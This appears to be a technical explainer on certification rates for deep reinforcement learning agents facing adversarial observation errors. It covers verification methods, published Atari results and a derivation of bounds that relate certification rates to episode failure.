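# Certification rates along reinforcement learning trajectories and what they say about episode failure

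## Certified actions, certification rates and failed episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that earn more. Such agents play video games, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars. Most use a neural network to turn an observation into an action. A change in the input too small for a person to notice can flip a neural network's output, so a tiny sensor error can lead the agent to take a badly wrong action.

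The certification rate measures one kind of protection against this. It is the share of the states an agent visits in which a proof guarantees that its action won't change as long as the observation error stays within a fixed size. Researchers report it next to the agent's scores. The rate describes single decisions, but users mostly care about whole episodes, such as whether the car crashes or the game ends in a loss, so a rate of 0.98 does not by itself show that an agent is nearly immune to failure.

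### A small driving task

The running example is a simulated highway, one of four problems on which *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested a method of certifying agents. At each time step, the *state* is a table with one row for the agent's car and four for the cars closest to it. Each row holds a car's position, its velocity and a marker value. The agent picks one of five *actions*: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. The simulator then moves all the cars and produces the next state. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and an *episode* is one drive from start to finish.

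Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the agent earns 1 point for every step without a collision, and that a drive ends after 40 steps or at the first crash. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is just the number of steps the car survives, 40 at best.

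Many of the agents in this field choose actions by *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best available action at every later step:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates these numbers from experience. The agent then acts *greedily*, taking the action with the highest estimate.

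Suppose a slow truck is ahead and the left lane is empty. The network might rate moving left at 31, slowing down at 30, doing nothing at 12, moving right at 9 and speeding up at 4. The greedy agent moves left. The *action gap* is the difference between the best action's value and another action's value. It is 1 for slowing down, which is a good alternative, and 27 for speeding up, which would probably make the car hit the truck from behind.

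### An adversary that changes only what the agent observes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of observation errors in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They add to the usual setting an adversary $\nu$ that gives the agent a false observation $\nu(s)$ when the true state is $s$. The agent takes the action $\pi(\nu(s))$, but the environment still transitions from $s$. On the highway, the truck stays where it is and only the reading of its position shifts, so the car carries out a maneuver suited to a slightly different road. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and hits a wall.

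In other research on robustness, the adversary can alter the physics of the environment or act as a second player, but here it does neither. It picks the most damaging error available at each step, unlike ordinary sensor noise, which follows some probability distribution and is harmless most of the time.

Without a limit on its power the adversary could show the agent anything, so researchers fix a *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$. The adversary may choose any observation in the set

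$$B_\varepsilon(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s}-s\| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Zhang and colleagues use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which every number in the observation can move by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time. Wu and colleagues use the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, which limits the combined size of the changes, so values of $\varepsilon$ in the two norms are not comparable. For Atari video games, where the observation is an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 1/255$, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The adversary has the full budget at every time step, regardless of how much it used earlier.

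Papers differ in how much the adversary may remember. Zhang and colleagues analyze an adversary whose choice depends only on the current true state. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a real attacker can learn from the agent's behavior at earlier steps to strengthen later attacks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) keeps the same basic setting, in which the observation has a bounded error and the true state is unchanged.

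### Certified states and the certification rate

A visited state $s$ is *certified* at budget $\varepsilon$ if a proof shows that

$$\pi(\hat{s}) = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every } \hat{s} \in B_\varepsilon(s).$$

For a greedy agent, this means the chosen action keeps the highest Q-value for every observation the adversary can show within the budget. This holds even if the adversary remembers earlier steps, because the proof covers every observation in the set and so every strategy for choosing among them. At a certified state, the adversary cannot change the agent's action for that step, so the reward and next state are what they would have been without the attack.

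Failed attacks cannot prove that the adversary is unable to change the action, because a better attack might succeed. A *verifier* can prove it by bounding the network's outputs over all the allowed observations at once. These bounds are always correct but may be loose, so a state can be uncertified either because the adversary can change the action or because the bounds are too loose to prove that it can't.

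*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) defines the *robust radius* of a policy at a state as the size of the largest neighborhood in which the policy's decision stays the same. This radius is a property of the network and usually takes a lot of computation to find. The *certified radius* is the largest budget for which a given method can prove that the action doesn't change. It can be smaller than the robust radius but never larger.

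To get the certification rate, one runs the policy without any adversary, collects the $N$ states it visits, and counts:

$$\mathrm{CR}_\varepsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,s_i \text{ is certified at } \varepsilon\,\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The fraction of states that the verifier certifies is called the action certification rate (ACR) or the certified ratio. An episode without an adversary is a *clean run*. Ten clean runs of 40 steps each give 400 states, and if the verifier certifies 392 of them, the rate is 0.98.

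The average gives each state the same weight. It doesn't show which eight states failed, whether they occurred in one drive or eight, or what the agent was doing at the time. It also doesn't measure whether the actions are good. A policy that always slows down, whatever it observes, has a certification rate of 1 at every budget but drives very badly.

The definition, and therefore the certification rate, also requires a finite list of actions. If the agent sets a steering angle, almost any error in the observation changes the angle a little, so no action can be certified as unchanged. For such tasks, Zhang and colleagues instead bound how far the action can move.

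### A measure borrowed from image classification

Zhang and colleagues introduced the rate in 2020 in a table of results for the Atari games Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. They computed it over 50 episodes and listed it below each agent's reward with and without attacks. In 2019, Fischer, Mirman and colleagues had also certified the actions of Atari agents in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but they reported the average size of the region in which the action provably stays the same. The rate is a fraction of states, which is easier to read, and later papers adopted it.

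The certification rate resembles *certified accuracy*, a familiar measure from image classification. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes certified accuracy as the percentage of test images that a classifier is guaranteed to label correctly under perturbations of a given size. The certification rate is close to this, with visited states in place of test images and actions in place of labels. Zhang and colleagues draw the same parallel when they train their Q-learning agents, treating the agent's preferred action as the "correct" label.

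The correct label for an image of a cat does not depend on the classifier, so replacing the label with the agent's preferred action removes an independent standard of correctness. The driver who always slows down gets a perfect score because each action is compared only with what the driver would have done anyway.

The larger difference is that a test set of images is fixed before anyone runs the classifier, and the images are independent of one another. If an adversary makes the classifier mislabel image 17, image 18 doesn't change, and the total rises by only one error. So a certified accuracy of 98 percent on a test set means that an adversary can cause errors on at most 2 percent of its images.

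An agent has no such ceiling, because its action at one step determines the next state. Suppose the car comes up behind the truck in one of the eight uncertified states, and the adversary changes "move left" to "do nothing." The car is now closer to the truck, with less time to react, in a position that may not occur in any of the ten clean drives. The 0.98 does not cover that position, because nobody ran the verifier on it. The position may also be uncertified, in which case the adversary can cause a second wrong action from a worse starting point.

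Certification rates also make it hard to compare agents. Classifiers can be evaluated on the same test set, but agents that drive differently visit different states, and each agent's rate is computed only on the states it visits. A cautious agent that stays in the right-hand lane may have a high rate simply because it seldom has a close decision to make. Zhang and colleagues write that for most tasks, the dynamics and rewards are too complex to give a "certified reward" that would correspond to a classifier's certified test error.

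### Worst-case return and episode failure

The quantity that a robustness claim is finally about is the *worst-case return*, the lowest total reward an adversary within the budget can force over an episode. In the notation of Oikarinen and colleagues, with $\delta_t$ for the error added at step $t$,

$$R_{\mathrm{wc}} = \min_{\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t).$$

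The expectation accounts for possible randomness in the environment. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the expectation is not needed, and the worst-case return from a given start is a single number.

A policy that performs well on clean observations can still perform very badly in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a toy environment with three states and two actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and at most 1 point per step, the best ordinary policy earns a return of 100 from every state. An adversary that can show the agent any of the three states in place of any other reduces this to 0, because it can make the agent choose wrongly at every step. A policy that always chooses between the two actions with equal probability earns 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations.

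*Episode failure* is an outcome that falls below a stated standard, such as a crash, a lost game, or a return under some threshold. The standard needs to be stated because an episode can have a high return and still be unsafe. In the driving task, a car that crashes just before the end has a return of 38 or 39 out of 40, even though the crash is a failure by any ordinary standard. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) therefore separates three aims: proving that the policy's actions cannot change, proving a lower limit on total reward, and proving that the agent stays safe. The certification rate relates to the first aim, but people use it mostly to judge reward and safety.

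How useful the certification rate is for predicting episode failure depends partly on where the uncertified states lie. A *hazard* is a part of the state space where a wrong action can lead to episode failure. Eight uncertified states on an empty road, where slowing down is nearly as good as changing lanes, may barely affect the agent's performance, but the same number just behind the truck could make every drive in which they occur fail. Uncertified states might gather away from hazards, because near-ties between actions are easy to flip and choosing the wrong one does little harm. They could equally gather near hazards if dangerous situations are rare in training and the network's estimates there are poor.

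The rate also depends on which states the agent visits. It describes clean runs, but a single successful attack can lead the agent to different states, where the share of certified states may be much lower, or higher.

The definition of the certification rate does not guarantee that an agent with a rate of 0.98 will do better in its worst episodes than one with a rate of 0.90. This matters to someone choosing between the two agents.

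## How a certification rate is computed and what can distort it

One agent can have a higher certification rate than another because its actions are harder to change, or only because its network is easier to verify. Loose bounds leave some actions uncertified even though no allowed perturbation could change them, and the number of such actions depends on the certification method, the budget and how the network was trained.

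### Bounding the network's outputs

Let $a^*$ be the action the agent prefers at the true state $s$. For every other action $a$, Zhang and colleagues compute a number $u_a$ such that

$$Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*) \le u_a \quad \text{for every } \hat{s} \in B_\varepsilon(s).$$

If no $u_a$ exceeds zero, no other action can overtake $a^*$ anywhere within the budget, and the state is certified.

The way to get such bounds with the least computation is *interval bound propagation*. It starts from the range of each input number, works out the range each unit in the first layer can reach, and carries those ranges through the later layers to the output.

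A very small network is enough to show the steps. It reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two hidden units and two actions:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2),$$
$$Q(\text{left}) = 2h_1 + h_2, \qquad Q(\text{slow}) = h_1 + 2h_2.$$

At the state $(1,\ 0.5)$, the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, which gives moving left a score of 3.5 and slowing down a score of 2.5, so the agent moves left.

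If each input can be off by 0.1, $h_1$ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and $h_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7. Moving left scores at least $2(1.3) + 0.3 = 2.9$, and slowing down scores at most $1.7 + 2(0.7) = 3.1$. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that moving left always scores higher.

The overlap is an artifact because the low score for "left" uses $h_1 = 1.3$ and the high score for "slow" uses $h_1 = 1.7$, but a single observation gives only one value of $h_1$. Bounding the difference between the scores avoids this mistake. The difference $Q(\text{slow}) - Q(\text{left})$ equals $h_2 - h_1$, which is at most $0.7 - 1.3 = -0.6$, so the state is certified.

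This method also fails at a budget of 0.3. Now $h_2$ can reach 1.1 and $h_1$ can fall to 0.9, which gives a bound of $+0.2$. The calculation still treats the two hidden units as independent, although both rise and fall with $x_1$.

A *convex relaxation* keeps track of that dependence. It encloses the bent function $\max(0,z)$ between straight lines, which lets the verifier bound the outputs by linear functions of the inputs. Here $z = x_1 - x_2$ runs from $-0.1$ to 1.1, and the line $\tfrac{11}{12}(z + 0.1)$ is never below $\max(0,z)$ on that range. Therefore

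$$h_2 - h_1 \;\le\; \tfrac{11}{12}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) - (x_1 + x_2) \;\le\; -0.35,$$

and the proof succeeds again. An exact answer comes from treating the cases $z \ge 0$ and $z < 0$ separately, since the network is linear in each. The true maximum is $-0.4$.

| Method | Bound on $Q(\text{slow}) - Q(\text{left})$ at budget 0.3 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each action | 2.5 | 0.083 |
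| Range of the difference | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Convex relaxation | −0.35 | 0.417 |
| Exact, by cases | −0.4 | 0.5 |

The network and the state are the same in every row, but the certified radius varies sixfold. At a budget of 0.3, two of the four methods would certify this state. An adversary can actually change the action only with a budget above 0.5. For example, at the observation $(1,\ -0.05)$, slowing down scores 3.05 and moving left scores 2.95.

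The slack is usually much larger in a real network, because an 84 by 84 Atari image has 7,056 numbers that can all shift at once and each layer adds its own slack to what it receives. According to Zhang and colleagues, interval propagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network normally, while the tightest relaxations can be a few orders of magnitude slower. They train with an intermediate method because the loose interval bounds can make training unstable.

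### Exact verifiers and what they could add

Given enough time, a *complete* verifier either proves, for every state, that the action can't change or returns an observation that changes it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists several complete verifiers that work directly on trained policies, including Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN combines convex relaxations with *branch and bound*, which splits a problem into smaller cases whenever the bounds are too loose to decide it.

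In the small network, the relaxation gives a bound of $+0.1$ at a budget of 0.45 and fails to certify the state. Splitting at $z = 0$ gives bounds of $-0.1$ and $-0.6$ for the two cases, so the state is certified. One hidden unit that may be on or off requires two cases, but $k$ such units can require $2^k$. The underlying problem is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Marzari and colleagues consider the trade-off between precision and scale especially severe for policies with high-dimensional inputs.

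In practice, researchers stop the verifier after a time limit, which leaves a third group of states that are neither proved nor broken. Researchers who use a complete verifier should report the size of this group, because a longer time limit could raise the certification rate.

A better verifier can raise the certification rate by at most the share of states still uncertified. On the Atari game RoadRunner, the agent that Oikarinen and colleagues trained with their method, RADIAL, has a rate of 0.994, so an exact method could raise it by at most 0.006. A rate of 0 could in principle rise to 1. A test that takes little compute can narrow this range by attacking each visited state once and counting how often the action changes. States where the action changes can never be certified, so if 30 percent of the actions change, the true share of unchangeable actions is at most 0.7.

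Some newer tools relax the guarantee to save time. PT-LiRPA, from 2025, bounds the probability that an observation from the allowed region leads to an unsafe action. Such a bound suits random sensor noise, but an adversary can search for the rare observation that causes one. States that pass only a probabilistic test therefore shouldn't count toward a certification rate as defined here.

### Networks with a built-in limit

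Nie and colleagues avoid most of the work of computing bounds by changing the network. In their design, SortRL, each unit adds a constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and forms a weighted sum, using positive weights that total at most 1. None of these operations can enlarge a change in the input, so if every number in the observation changes by at most $\varepsilon$, every action's score also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Such a network is *1-Lipschitz* in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

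The certificate depends on the *margin*, the gap between the best and second-best scores. Under a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon$, the best score can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up can rise by at most $\varepsilon$, so the margin shrinks by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the margin is at least $2\varepsilon$, the action cannot change. The certified radius is therefore half the margin. For a budget of 1/255, the required margin is about 0.008. SortRL learns its scores by copying the choices of an ordinary teacher agent. They are not Q-values, so a small margin doesn't mean that two actions are about equally good.

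The test can still miss safe states, because the two scores may never approach each other at their maximum rates. In the small network above, each score can change by up to 4 times the change in the observation, so the test gives a certified radius of $1/(2 \times 4) = 0.125$. The true radius is larger, at 0.5, because the scores tend to rise and fall together.

SortRL's training penalizes small margins. For the video games, it penalizes correct choices with margins up to $2.2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the network should resist. This threshold is just above the margin the certificate needs. The resulting certification rates for errors up to 1/255 range from 0.997 to 1.000 on four Atari games. For these games, Nie and colleagues added two ordinary linear layers after the sorting layers to make the network more expressive, and they used interval bounds to handle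 the added layers.

### Certificates from random noise

Wu and colleagues take a third approach, *randomized smoothing*, which does not look inside the network. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation many times and average the Q-values:

$$\widetilde{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, Q(s+\Delta,\, a).$$

The smoothed policy $\tilde{\pi}$ takes the action with the highest average. A small change to the observation barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the averages change slowly. If all Q-values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, each average can be rescaled to a number between 0 and 1:

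$$p(a) = \frac{\widetilde{Q}(s,a)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

With $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the best and second-best actions, the certified radius in the $\ell_2$ norm is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(p(a_1)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(p(a_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. (Wu and colleagues extend the idea to lower-ranked actions when they search for worst-case episodes.)

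When two actions have nearly equal values, the certified radius is small, even if either action would be acceptable. On the highway, suppose the smoothed values are 31 for moving left and 30 for slowing down, with a range of 0 to 40 and $\sigma = 0.1$. The radius is 0.004. If slowing down were not an option and the next-best action had a value of 12, the radius would be 0.064.

The *certified ratio* $\eta_r$ is the fraction of time steps whose certified radius is at least $r$. Plotting $\eta_r$ against $r$ shows the certification rate at every budget. Changing the noise level $\sigma$ shifts the whole curve. More noise makes the averages steadier but also brings the values of the top two actions closer together, and the best $\sigma$ depends on the task and the agent.

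The result also depends on the range assumed for the Q-network's outputs. An image classifier's confidence always lies between 0 and 1, but a Q-network's range isn't known in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a finite set of states and clip any value outside it. Clipping keeps the formula valid, but an estimate that is too wide makes the radii smaller. In the highway example, a range of −20 to 60 reduces the radius from 0.064 to 0.030. An estimate that is too narrow can create ties by clipping the values of good actions to the same number.

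The other step is sampling. The average over all possible noise is unknown, so the method draws $m$ noisy copies and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. With confidence level $\alpha$, it lowers the estimate for $a_1$ and raises the estimate for $a_2$ by

$$(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

With a range of 40 and $\alpha = 0.05$, this correction is 1.55 for 1,000 samples and 0.49 for 10,000. The near-tie of 31 to 30 gets no certificate with 1,000 samples and barely gets one with 10,000, so the certification rate depends partly on the number of samples. Sampling error can also make a certificate wrong, with probability up to $2\alpha$. Over thousands of states, a few certificates may be false unless $\alpha$ is very small.

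Most importantly, the certificate applies only to the smoothed policy. The original network may choose a different action in the same state. For example, it may assign a high value to moving left only in a narrow band of positions, and averaging over noise can remove that peak. A user who certifies the smoothed policy but runs the original one has no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to average over many noisy copies of its input at every step, and its clean return may differ from the original's.

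Some later research on smoothing uses the same terms for quantities other than the share of certified states. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) defines the certified radius in terms of a target for the expected return of the whole episode, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* bounds an expected utility of smoothed policies.

### A rate of zero without a lost point

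An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the clearest example of how far a failed proof can be from a successful attack. Their SA-DQN is a deep Q-network trained with an extra penalty, which applies when some observation within the budget brings another action's Q-value too close to that of the preferred action, or above it. The penalty depends on the most harmful such observation, and they trained two versions that handle this differently. One searches for the observation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the observation in the direction that most favors a change of action. The other uses a convex relaxation to bound the harm from all allowed observations.

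Agents with a certification rate of zero can score very differently under attack. The version trained with PGD has a rate of 0.0 on all four Atari games at a budget of 1/255. On Pong, it still scored 21.0, the highest possible score, in 50 episodes in which a 10-step PGD attack disturbed its observations. An ordinary DQN also has a rate of 0.0 on Pong, but it scored −21.0, the lowest possible score, under the same attack.

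The version trained with the convex relaxation also scored 21.0 under attack, with a certification rate of 1.000. Its training lowers the same type of bound that a verifier later computes. PGD training makes the network resist the attacks it finds but does not directly lower those bounds, which can stay wide. Oikarinen and colleagues note a similar effect in image classification, where verifiers can give loose certificates for ordinary networks and much better ones for networks whose training includes the bounds.

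The Pong result does not prove that the PGD-trained agent is safe. It faced the kind of attack it had trained against, and a stronger attack might beat it. Zhang and colleagues tried a longer, 50-step attack only on the convex version. A perfect score also doesn't show that every action stayed the same, since changing an action in Pong may not affect the score. On the other games, the attack lowered the same agent's score from 33.9 to 23.7 on Freeway and from 34,032 to 20,402 on RoadRunner. It must have changed the agent's action in some uncertified states there, because the scores would not have fallen so much otherwise.

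In a second example, Oikarinen and colleagues trained a Pong agent with A3C, a standard algorithm that learns action probabilities, and used no robustness method. Nie and colleagues list its certification rate as 0.0, yet it scored 21.0 under PGD attacks at budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, then fell to −17.85 at 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its resistance to small attacks partly to pooling layers, which cancel many small changes in the image, and partly to the greater randomness of A3C training.

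### Continuous actions

A robot controller that outputs a force or a joint angle gives no separate score for each possible action, so a verifier has no rival scores to bound. The limit that Zhang and colleagues put on the movement of the action, in place of a certification rate, is a number $U_s$ with

$$U_s \ge \max_{\hat{s}\in B_\varepsilon(s)} \|\pi(\hat{s}) - \pi(s)\|.$$

Zhang and colleagues average this limit over the states of 50 episodes. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose actions are numbers from −1 to 1, the average is 0.050 for an agent trained with their penalty and 2.612 for an ordinary one. When a policy draws its action from a probability distribution, they bound how far the error can shift that distribution, as measured by the KL divergence. For a simulated humanoid, the bounds are 3.5 with the penalty and about 925,000 without it. The ordinary agents had larger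 bounds even though Zhang and colleagues used a tighter verifier on them than on those trained with the penalty.

These limits can also be loose. On a pole-balancing task, the average limits look similar, at 0.787 for the robust agent and 0.992 for the ordinary agent. But under the strongest attack for each, the robust agent kept its full reward of 1,000, while the ordinary agent's reward fell to 92.

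One could compute the percentage of states in which the action changes by less than some tolerance, but would have to choose that tolerance for each task. For example, a one-degree steering error matters more at high speed than in a parking lot.

### When two published rates are comparable

The convex version of SA-DQN has a RoadRunner certification rate of 0.475 in the paper by Zhang and colleagues and 0.602 in the one by Oikarinen and colleagues. Both papers report a budget of 1/255, and the clean scores are close, at 44,638 and 45,870. The first rate comes from 50 episodes and the second from 20. The verifier or details of the game setup may also differ, and neither paper explains the gap. The paper by Nie and colleagues also lists 60.2 percent, but this is almost certainly a copy of Oikarinen and colleagues' result rather than a third measurement, because the whole row of scores and error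 margins is identical.

Much smaller gaps can change a ranking. On BankHeist, Oikarinen and colleagues report a rate of 0.981 for their own RADIAL agent and 0.976 for SA-DQN. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.984 for SA-DQN, which would rank it above RADIAL.

A published rate should be reported with its budget, norm and input scale. A larger budget can only reduce the share of actions that no error within the budget can change. SA-DQN has a rate of 1.000 on Pong at 1/255, but a PGD attack at 5/255 cuts its score to −19.75. The norm matters because, for an image with $n$ pixels, an $\ell_2$ radius has to be $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as an $\ell_\infty$ budget to cover all the same errors. With 84 by 84 pixels the factor is 84, so an $\ell_2$ certificate covers the usual Atari budget of 1/255 only if its radius is at least 0.33. The input scale matters because the budget is in the same units.

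The report should name the verifier and its settings. The settings for output bounds include the type of relaxation, whether the verifier bounds each action separately or the difference between actions, and any time limit. Those for smoothing include the noise level, the number of samples, the confidence level and the estimated value range. The report should also specify whether the certificates apply to the original policy or a smoothed one.

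The number of episodes matters more than the number of states, because neighboring states in an episode are too similar to count as independent evidence. Frame skipping changes which states enter the count. In Oikarinen and colleagues' Atari tests, the agent picks an action once every four frames, so the verifier checks one decision for those four frames. An agent that acts on every frame would contribute four nearly identical states over the same period.

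Finally, a report should state whether its certification rate pools all states or averages the rates of individual episodes. Suppose one drive lasts 40 steps, all certified, and another ends in a crash after 10 steps, of which 5 are certified. Pooling the states gives 45 out of 50, or 0.90, while averaging the two drives' rates gives 0.75. Raw counts are also useful, because 4,999 certified states out of 5,000 gives a rate that rounds to 1.000.

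## What can be proved about an episode from its certification rate

Suppose the 5,000 states in the last example came from 25 episodes of 200 steps, with one uncertified state among them. In 24 of the episodes, every state is certified, so no attack within the budget could have changed what happened. In the other episode, the guarantee holds only until the agent reaches the uncertified state. The guarantee that a certification rate gives about an episode therefore depends on episode length and on how the uncertified states are spread across episodes.

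### What the proofs assume

The policy has to be deterministic and memoryless, so that the current observation alone determines the action. An agent with memory could take the right action despite a false observation, but store the error and act on it later. A certificate for the current action does not rule that out. Atari agents that read the last few frames still count as memoryless, provided the whole stack of frames is the observation.

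The environment may be random, but the adversary must have no influence over the randomness. In symbols,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t),$$

where $\xi_t$ stands for everything that chance decides at step $t$, such as whether the truck ahead brakes. In a simulator these values come from a random number generator, and fixing its seed fixes them all. An adversary that could also make the truck brake could create situations that almost never occur in clean runs, where nobody has checked the agent's actions.

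### Why no attack can change a fully certified episode

If every state visited in a clean run is certified, an adversary who chooses the observations cannot change the run, provided the starting state and the values of $\xi_t$ stay the same. The proof is by induction on the steps.

Both runs start in the same state. Suppose they are in the same true state $s_t$ at step $t$. The adversary shows the agent some observation $\hat{s}$ in $B_\varepsilon(s_t)$. Because $s_t$ is certified, $\pi(\hat{s}) = \pi(s_t)$, so the agent takes the same action in both runs. Since $\xi_t$ is also the same, both runs have the same reward and the same state at step $t+1$. The argument repeats until the episode ends.

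The proof holds even if the adversary knows the network's weights and every $\xi_t$ in advance. The result also covers any outcome that depends on the true states and actions, including returns, crashes and lost games.

Wu and colleagues state that in a deterministic environment, if the budget is below the smallest certified radius along a trajectory, no action changes and the return equals the clean return. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for their Pong agent, whose actions were all certified, but only for the initial states they tested, because each game starts from a random one and they consider it impractical to check them all.

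A certificate computed from random noise samples has an error probability of up to $2\alpha$ at each state, so the chance of at least one false certificate over 200 steps can reach $400\alpha$. Keeping that chance below 5 percent requires an $\alpha$ below 0.000125, which takes about three times as many noise samples as $\alpha = 0.05$ for the same sampling correction.

### The first uncertified step

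Let $\tau$ be the first step at which the clean run visits an uncertified state. The induction holds up to that point, so under any attack the agent still reaches $s_\tau$ and collects every reward before it. If the first uncertified state in a 40-step drive is at step 25, the car is sure to collect 24 points.

When rewards are never negative, the worst-case return is provably at least the average reward that the agent collects before its first uncertified step. Computing this lower limit requires no search.

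The clean run gives no information about what an attack can do from step $\tau$ on, because two environments can fit the same clean run and respond differently to an attack. Suppose that in the first, every action at $s_\tau$ leads to the same next state and reward, while in the second, any action except the agent's usual one causes an immediate crash. The clean agent never tries another action there, so its states, rewards and certificates are the same in both environments, and no calculation based only on the clean run can distinguish them. But if the adversary can change the action at $s_\tau$, the change does no harm in the first environment and ends the episode in the second.

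Certificates from later in the clean run don't help with this, because after a changed action the car may never reach those states.

### From the rate to the probability of failure

Suppose every episode lasts $T$ steps. Let $\rho$ be the certification rate averaged over all possible clean runs, and let $p_0$ be the probability that a clean run fails. A bound on failure under attack follows from the theorem about fully certified episodes by a short derivation, but it is not a published result.

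Replay each clean run with an adversary and the same chance events. If the attacked run fails, either the clean run also failed or the adversary changed something, which requires at least one uncertified state in the clean run. Therefore

$$P(\text{failure under attack}) \;\le\; p_0 + P(\text{at least one uncertified state}) \;\le\; p_0 + T(1-\rho).$$

The last step holds because a clean run contains $T(1-\rho)$ uncertified states on average, and the probability that it contains at least one is at most that average.

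The bound is useful only for rates very close to 1. With 200 steps and a rate of 0.98, the added term is 4, which puts no limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only when the rate is above 0.995. To keep it to 0.1, the rate must be at least 0.9995, which means at most one uncertified state in every ten episodes on average.

The bound is informative only for episodes shorter than $1/(1-\rho)$ steps. This limit is about 62 steps for the rate of 0.984 that Zhang and colleagues measured on BankHeist and about 167 steps for RADIAL's 0.994 on RoadRunner, and ordinary games last much longer than either.

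If episodes vary in length, $T$ can be the average length, as long as $\rho$ is the rate over the pooled states of all episodes. If $\rho$ is instead the average of the individual episodes' rates, $T$ has to be the longest possible length.

No better bound is possible from $T$, $\rho$ and $p_0$ alone. If one episode in ten contains a single uncertified state, and a wrong action there always makes the episode fail, an attack adds exactly 0.1 to the failure probability of an agent that otherwise never fails.

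Imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's recorded actions, faces the same problem. An attacked agent is like a flawed copy of the clean agent that can make mistakes only in uncertified states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. If a copy has probability $e$ of choosing a different action from the expert at each state, its loss over $H$ steps is at most of order $\min\{H, eH^2\}$. The bound contains $H^2$ because a mistake can happen at any step and the copy may never recover. With 200 steps and $e = 0.02$, $eH^2$ is 800, which is more than the 200 points available. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss can grow this quickly even in a task with only three states.

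Continuous actions make the problem worse, because a verifier can only bound how far the action moves, and small movements can compound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes seemingly harmless tasks in which the imitator's error when it acts is exponentially larger, in the length of the episode, than its error on the expert's own data. For example, if deviations grow by 10 percent per step, a deviation of 0.001 reaches about 14 after 100 steps. A certificate for a discrete action avoids this because the deviation is exactly zero.

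### Discounted returns and a bound over all states

A similar derivation limits the loss of return when rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The certification rate now has to weight earlier visits more heavily:

$$\rho_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t \text{ is certified}).$$

Nothing changes before step $\tau$. From then on, the adversary can at most take away all the remaining reward, which is worth no more than $\gamma^\tau R/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $\gamma^\tau$ is the discounted weight of the first uncertified visit, so it can't exceed the total discounted weight of all uncertified visits. That total averages $(1-\rho_\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying the two gives

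$$\text{lost return} \;\le\; \frac{R\,(1-\rho_\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

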